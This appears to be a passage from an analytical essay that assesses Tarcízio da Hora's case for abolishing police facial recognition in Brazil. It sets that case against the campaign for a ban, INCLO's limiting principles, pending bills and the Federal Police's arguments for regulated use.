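The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos used "epistemicide" for the destruction of systems of knowledge under colonial rule. The Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro applied it to what racism does to a person. In Carneiro's account, a society that denies Black people's authority as knowers constructs them as "non-being", people whom others define without giving them a recognised say. Da Hora extends this to software, where engineers decide in advance what counts as a face and as a likeness, and the person in front of the camera can't dispute either decision. Families and neighbours still recognise one another, but institutions give their knowledge less weight than they give the embedding.

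Da Hora's main example is Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police held for thirty hours over a false match. When Williams said he was not the man in the surveillance image, an officer replied, "The computer says it's you." The case of José Domingos Leitão, the bricklayer from Piauí, fits the theory at least as well, because his neighbour could have cleared him but police relied on the match.

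Other cases fit da Hora's argument less well. When officers in central Rio stopped the wrong people, ordinary identity checks corrected the mistaken matches, so the software didn't have the final authority she describes. How much weight a match carries depends on police procedure, which can change, as well as on the software.

Da Hora anticipates the objection that surveillance makes Black people hypervisible, which seems like the opposite of erasure. She replies that the system makes them visible only as data. On Carneiro's definition, they lose authority over how others know them, and being watched more closely doesn't restore it. This answers the objection but leaves open how much of that authority anyone should have. Nobody can decide whether a witness recognises them, and a murder suspect has no obvious right to control how police identify him.

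### Does abolition follow?

Da Hora's case for abolition starts from the premise that facial recognition has to replace the face with numbers. She argues that governing people by those numbers, in a racially unequal society, takes away their say in how institutions know them. Greater accuracy would improve the numbers but wouldn't give people any more say. She therefore concludes that improving the technology can't remove the harm, and that institutions should refuse to use it at all.

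If replacing the face is the harm, better accuracy can't remove it. But the argument for abolition needs another premise, because people accept many harms they can't remove. Surgery, for example, always wounds the patient but is often worth it. Da Hora would also have to show that the harm outweighs the benefits, or that no benefit can justify it.

Da Hora argues, in part, that reform helps the technology spread, because once an institution can call its system more accurate or less biased, it has a reason to use it more widely. This is plausible, and the Military Police officers who studied Rio's cameras cited their supplier's ranking in NIST's tests. But it is a prediction about how institutions will behave, and it could turn out to be wrong if a law limits use.

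The best-known argument for police facial recognition is that it finds missing children and violent suspects. Da Hora accepts that these cases are real but replies that they serve to justify a permanent system that also scans everyone else, built by people who won't be subject to it. Far more of the arrests in central Rio were for unpaid child support than for killings, which supports the first part of this reply.

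The reply is weaker against a single photo search after a murder, which doesn't continuously scan passers-by. A supporter could propose allowing only such searches. That rule would meet da Hora's objection to mass surveillance but wouldn't prevent the worst errors, since the false matches against Leitão and Williams both came from still images rather than live street cameras.

### Fingerprints, identity photographs and error data

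An argument against reducing a body to data could easily condemn too much, including fingerprints and identity photographs. A fingerprint system isolates the print, aligns it, records where the ridges end or divide, and compares the resulting template with those on file. Like facial recognition, it needs a threshold for declaring a match. Galton, whose composite portraits da Hora treats as an ancestor of facial recognition, also wrote a founding book on fingerprints. An identity photograph is a cropped image of a face in a standard pose. Yet Gildeane Taislane Santos was freed in Aracaju because her parents brought her identity card to the station.

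Da Hora sees part of this problem, conceding that if standardising were wrong regardless of history, using a thermometer would be violence. Da Hora argues that it is wrong to force people to fit a standard they didn't choose when the standard reflects an unequal history and the consequences fall unequally, but that identification is not wrong in itself.

This exempts the thermometer, but it weakens the claim that the harm lies in the method itself. A phone that recognises its owner also crops, aligns and embeds a face, but the owner can switch the feature off and use a code. If unlocking a phone this way is acceptable, consent and power matter more than the embedding, and a reformer can try to change them by giving people a way to challenge a match.

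Fingerprints are harder to exempt, because police have long collected them from people with little choice. Da Hora may be willing to include them, since the paper criticises Aadhaar, India's identity system, which uses fingerprints and iris scans, for making welfare depend on biometrics. Unlike a fingerprint scanner, a police camera can search a whole crowd from a distance without anyone knowing. That is a good reason to treat facial recognition more strictly, but it is an argument about surveillance and would apply even if the software used no embeddings.

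Da Hora writes that equal error rates would not address the central problem. Still, the paper relies on NIST's error rates, at least eight wrongful arrests of Black people in the United States and the Brazilian figure of 90.5 per cent. (For the American arrests it cites a 2016 report, which is too early to cover Williams's arrest in 2020.) Without any evidence of racial inequality, only the general objection to standardising people would remain, and da Hora has already said that this isn't enough. But the evidence could concern something other than errors, such as a warrant list made up mostly of Black people, which would support the charge of racial harm even if every match were correct.

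### What da Hora proposes instead

Da Hora offers three alternatives. In self-sovereign identity systems, people hold digital credentials and choose which to show, so they could prove their age, for example, without handing over a face scan. In community-based verification, people who know someone confirm their identity. The third is to stop making rights and services depend on biometrics and instead check identity in person or with consent.

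Checking identity in person is the easiest to put into practice because public offices already do it. Digital credentials usually require a phone and an issuer that has already verified the applicant's identity, often from a photograph or fingerprint. People also need a way to recover the credentials if they lose the phone. Community verification would have helped Leitão, whose neighbour knew where he had been. But it could exclude newcomers, or make people depend on whoever controls the neighbourhood, which is a serious risk in parts of Rio where armed groups hold power.

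All three are mainly ways for people to prove who they are when they want to. They could replace facial recognition at a welfare office, but they won't find someone hiding from the police. Under abolition, police would have to go back to finding such people through addresses, informants and ordinary investigation, which is how police in central Rio still served most of their warrants in 2024.

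## The campaign for a ban and the case for regulated use

The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira calls for Brazil to ban facial recognition in public security. The proposed ban would not cover most other uses, so it is narrower than the abolition da Hora argues for. The campaign grew out of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of about 60 organisations that lobbies on internet policy. The coalition launched it in June 2022 at the Fórum da Internet no Brasil, a national conference, according to Brasil de Fato (2023). Some accounts give May, probably because the conference opened on the last day of that month.

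The campaign's founding text, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Carta Aberta pelo Banimento Total do Uso das Tecnologias Digitais de Reconhecimento*, is dated 8 March 2022. The coalition emailed it on 20 June to a Senate commission drafting a national AI law. About 50 organisations signed the letter, including CESeC. CESeC's national counts of projects remain the best known, but they come from an organisation that wants a ban.

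Much of the campaign's work is education. *Miniguia para juristas sobre o uso de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (Moreira, 2022) is a guide for lawyers based on a workshop with Rio's public defenders. It explains how facial recognition differs from photographic recognition and collects cases of error. In one, police in the Federal District accused Eduardo Wendel Pereira dos Santos of a bus robbery that took place while he was at a registry office with his mother. In another, a mother in Salvador says an officer pointed a gun at the head of her disabled son, whom the cameras had misidentified as a robber.

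Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira offers its supporters masks, stencils and a card game whose players vote on facial recognition before and after playing. *Surveillance Algorithms* describes a 2024 handbook that the campaign worked on with the digital rights group Access Now. It advises people whom police arrest by mistake to identify themselves and ask bystanders to film. EPIC (2024), an American privacy organisation, gave the campaign its international award in Brussels that May. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, a study of three Brazilian campaigns for a ban, found that their main challenge was reaching people who are not constantly online, who are also among the cameras' main targets.

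### Why a ban and not a moratorium

The letter's signatories reject a moratorium because they think constant, indiscriminate surveillance violates people's rights in itself. They believe no safeguard or correction would make it acceptable, even if the software never made a mistake. They argue that mass scanning treats everyone as a suspect and that people who expect surveillance may stay away from protests. They also argue that fewer errors on the faces of persecuted groups would let the state track those groups more easily, which is a good reason not to treat better software as the whole solution.

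Congress can repeal a ban by passing another law, but the police would have to persuade legislators to do so. A moratorium "until the technology is accurate" could instead end when a vendor produced a good test result.

The campaign also uses arguments that justify only a moratorium. The letter cites a finding that 98 per cent of the faces British police systems had flagged as fugitives by 2018 were misidentified. Moreira's guide concludes that the technology "in its current state of development" isn't worth its cost. Iara Moura, a member of the campaign, relied on similar error figures in an opinion piece for Brasil de Fato before the 2022 election. These figures are effective in a debate, but if the campaign relied on them alone, it would have to drop its demand for a ban if they improved.

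The letter's claim that facial recognition depends on classifying bodies, for example by sex and gender, is also too broad. Some products do guess gender, but software that compares embeddings doesn't need to. Pablo Nunes of CESeC gave a better example of harm when he told Brasil de Fato that some trans people had lost their transport passes because a camera system flagged their identity as doubtful.

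### Da Hora's part in the campaign

Da Hora signed the open letter as an individual, identified as a "computer scientist". Horrara Moreira coordinates the campaign and wrote the lawyers' guide, so its detailed legal arguments should not be attributed to da Hora. But by signing the letter, da Hora did endorse its central demand, a ban on police use rather than a moratorium.

Da Hora's quoted remarks in *Surveillance Algorithms* are more cautious. Da Hora warns that Brazil has often used surveillance for authoritarian ends, under the military dictatorship and more recently at protests, but doesn't call for a ban. Da Hora also lists the lack of regulation as one reason the technology is risky, which a supporter of regulated use could accept. Da Hora's 2026 paper on Frankenstein calls for refusing the technology altogether.

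The article also credits da Hora with collaborating on *Eyes on the Watchers* (2025), a report by INCLO, a network of 17 civil liberties organisations from around the world. Staff of the network and its member organisations wrote the original with an academic in Dublin. Da Hora worked on the Portuguese translation, *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025), as one of nine people credited with revising it. Conectas, which joined the network in April 2025, published the translation with Instituto da Hora.

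The two Brazilian organisations added a preface, which is the clearest statement on police use from the institute da Hora directs. They write that facial recognition should not be used for public security, because its risks outweigh any possible benefits.

### Does the INCLO report seek a ban?

INCLO's authors favour a ban, but most of their 18 principles are limits on use. They write in the introduction that police use must be banned because nobody can deploy the technology safely, and in the conclusion that the best option is for police not to use it at all. The principles are a fallback for countries whose police use it anyway. Under them:

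- Police may not run facial recognition on live or recorded video.
- A judge must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, a senior officer independent of the investigation can approve it, but police must still ask a judge within 48 hours.
- Officers may not question, arrest or detain anyone on the strength of a match alone, or of a match plus a witness who picks out the same person.
- Police must tell people whom they have misidentified, and publish yearly figures on such errors.
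- An independent body must oversee the systems and have the power to shut them down.

These limits are severe, and Rio's street cameras would break the first one every time they scanned a face. Police could still search with a photograph, under detailed rules that INCLO sets out. The rule on witnesses is particularly good, because facial recognition makes honest mistakes by witnesses more likely. If the software finds a lookalike, a victim who sees that person's photograph may well pick it out, and the police would then have two pieces of evidence that are wrong for the same reason.

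The preface fits da Hora's abolitionism, but the principles are harder to reconcile with it. Da Hora argues that reform helps the technology spread by making it look respectable, and INCLO says it hopes police forces will use the principles to write their protocols. An abolitionist can still support the principles for tactical reasons, because INCLO also wants lawyers to use them in court against existing systems, and few Brazilian projects would survive if judges applied them. But a police force that did comply could defend itself by citing a human rights network's standards, even though INCLO says it does not endorse any police use of the technology.

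### What a ban would cover

In the open letter, the signatories ask every level of government to ban the use of facial recognition in public security, including through private contractors. Governments would have to stop existing projects, even those where policing is a secondary purpose, and help people whose rights they had violated seek redress. They would have to publish what each project cost, whom police stopped and arrested, and how often the system was wrong. The signatories also ask companies not to supply the technology, banks not to finance it, and public defenders and prosecutors to challenge it in court.

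Under the ban, people could still unlock their phones with their faces, and banks, airports and the pension service could still use facial recognition to check identity. Police could still use ordinary cameras and show photographs to witnesses. A system that checks transport passes for fraud would fall outside the ban unless police also used it to look for suspects. The letter mentions other biometric surveillance, such as voice and DNA, but leaves it to other campaigns.

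A ban on facial recognition in public security might not cover criminal investigations. In a footnote, the signatories define public security by the police forces that provide it, including the civil police, who investigate crimes. They also note that a draft data protection law separates public security from criminal prosecution. A ban that followed that separation could stop street cameras but leave detectives free to search for a suspect's photograph. It would not protect someone like José Domingos Leitão, whom police jailed over a match between stored images. To prevent such cases, a law would have to include investigations explicitly.

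### The routes through the law

A sister campaign, #SaiDaMinhaCara ("get out of my face"), first sought laws from state assemblies and city councils. CESeC, the consumer institute IDEC and other organisations wrote a model bill, and on 21 June 2022 fifty legislators from 12 states and the Federal District filed versions of it. The São Paulo version, PL 385/2022, would bar public authorities from acquiring, developing or using facial recognition or information derived from it, or hiring others to do so. Nunes told Brasil de Fato that the bills focused on public spaces because the technology harms rights most there. State laws are more promising than municipal ones because states run the main police forces, and a city council could restrict its own cameras and municipal guard but not the state police.

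*Surveillance Algorithms* reports two bills in Congress that had not passed by late 2025. PL 3.495/2019 would impose a temporary moratorium, and PL 2.144/2021 would allow use under rules on transparency and audits.

The general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has gone further. The version that the Senate passed in December 2024 prohibits live biometric identification at a distance in public places but makes exceptions for police. These cover criminal investigations with a judge's permission, searches for victims and missing people, some crimes in progress, and the serving of arrest warrants. The last exception is broad enough to cover the main way Brazilian police use the cameras, and a city could rely on it to scan every passer-by all year for people with warrants.

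Coalizão Direitos na Rede supported the bill as a whole in July 2024 but asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security and criminal justice, according to Biometric Update's *As Brazil debates AI bill calls for facial recognition bans emerge*. The anti-corruption group Transparência Brasil objects to the bill's treatment of biometrics in its *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*, whose title misdates the bill. The group argues that checking the whole population against criminal databases imposes a collective "penalty of suspicion".

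The executive's main measure is justice ministry ordinance 961, of 24 June 2025. It sets guidelines for using technology in criminal investigation and police intelligence, rather than banning it. The ministry still influences the state police mainly through the funding it gives them.

Even the national human rights council has not recommended a ban. Its *Resolução nº 17, de 10 de novembro de 2025* (Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos, 2025) cites the European Parliament's call for a ban and a UNESCO recommendation to suspend the technology until there is proof that it works, but recommends safeguards for live use. The resolution attaches conditions to almost the same list of acts that the São Paulo bill forbids (obtaining, acquiring, retaining, selling, possessing and so on). One condition is scientific proof of effectiveness before use. If governments applied it strictly, it would work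 much like a moratorium, but the council can only recommend it.

| Measure | Effect | Latest dated stage |
|---|---|---|
| #SaiDaMinhaCara bills | State and city bans | Filed in June 2022 |
| PL 3.495/2019 | Federal moratorium | Not passed by late 2025 |
| PL 2.144/2021 | Regulated use | Not passed by late 2025 |
| PL 2338/2023 | Live use only under exceptions, including warrants | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber |
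| PL 1828/2023 | Rules on use by public bodies | Awaiting dispatch in the Senate on 1 September 2026 |
| Ordinance 961/2025 | Ministry guidelines | Issued in June 2025 and cited by the council that November |
| Resolution 17/2025 | Recommended safeguards | Adopted in November 2025 |

PL 1828/2023 is the only bill whose status is confirmed for the second half of 2026, and the status of the others may have changed since the dates shown. The plan for cameras at Copacabana's New Year's Eve was still going ahead in November 2026, so none of the bills had produced an effective national ban by then.

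### The case for regulated use

The Federal Police (Polícia Federal) argued against a ban before the same Senate commission, ten days before the coalition's letter arrived. In *Ofício nº 185/2022/DIREX/PF* (2022), the police argue that facial recognition can help to identify murderers, kidnappers and sex offenders, find fugitives and missing people, and fight human trafficking and terrorism. They point out that security is also a constitutional right and that the Supreme Court has held that individual rights are not absolute. They call a ban "radical" and want the state to set rules and audit use instead. They also warn that critics who rely on accuracy figures from a few years ago may be wrong about current software.

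The submission describes a procedure in which the software returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and a trained reviewer checks whether any of them could be the person. A forensic examiner can then compare the two faces in detail and write a report. A human makes the final decision and answers for any mistake, and the software's result is never definitive proof of a crime.

Two of the Federal Police's other arguments are weak. It warns that a ban would waste money governments have already spent, but keeping the cameras on would not recover that money. It also cites a count of 98 countries that use facial recognition and three that ban it, which shows only that the technology is widely used.

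The Conselho Nacional dos Direitos Humanos would add independent tests under real conditions, checks for differences between demographic groups and a record of every operation. It also recommends suspending any system that an impact report finds systematically discriminatory. These safeguards would greatly improve on current practice. Nunes said in 2022 that the police forces his team had asked kept no count of correct matches, errors or faces captured.

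Neither body sets a match threshold, and a single national figure would be a mistake because different products score similarity in different ways. According to a news report quoted in Moreira's guide, the system that flagged the woman in Copacabana in 2019 gave a likelihood of over 70 per cent that she was the fugitive. Rio's current threshold of 77 cannot be compared directly with that figure because it belongs to different software. Regulators could instead limit the number of false alerts. With 10,000 people on the list, a limit of one false alert per 100,000 innocent passers-by would require a false match rate of about one in a billion comparisons. Police could also meet the limit by shortening the list, for example by leaving out people who owe child support, which would focus the system on the dangerous fugitives its supporters talk about.

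### The campaign's reply

The campaign and its allies have good reason to doubt that human checks will work on the street. The preface to INCLO's Portuguese edition describes how police held an 80-year-old Black man for ten hours after cameras at a São Paulo health clinic misidentified him as a white man accused of rape. Anyone who compared the two photographs should have noticed the mistake. In central Rio, about one in five stops after an alert involved the wrong person, even though an analyst had already checked the match.

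Supporters can answer that these are failures to follow a procedure, and that training would reduce them. But the Federal Police's procedure, with its forensic examiner and written report, suits a detective who has a photograph and several days to work, not an officer who has a few minutes at most to find someone who just walked past a camera. The best safeguards are therefore available for photo searches but largely unavailable for live cameras, the use to which the letter's argument against mass surveillance most clearly applies.

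Careful checking also can't prevent harm from correct matches. The same preface describes a pregnant woman whom the technology identified at a public health clinic. According to press reports, the police treated her so aggressively that she gave birth early. Error rates also wouldn't measure the harm if people started avoiding clinics because they or their relatives had old warrants.

The letter's signatories reply that occasional benefits, such as finding missing people and violent fugitives, would not justify restricting the privacy of everyone who passes a camera, even if proven. This is their weakest reply, because they don't weigh the benefits against the loss of privacy. A parent whose child has disappeared could reasonably disagree, particularly if the system deleted every other face at once. Their argument about abuse is stronger. The police can use a network meant for finding fugitives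 to find protesters by changing the list, and nobody in the street would notice. Biometric Update reports that authorities have already used facial recognition to identify people who stormed government buildings in Brasília in January 2023. Many Brazilians would call that a proper use, but the same software could identify people at a peaceful march. INCLO would forbid this by law, but the rule would protect protesters only if somebody outside the police could see who was on the list.
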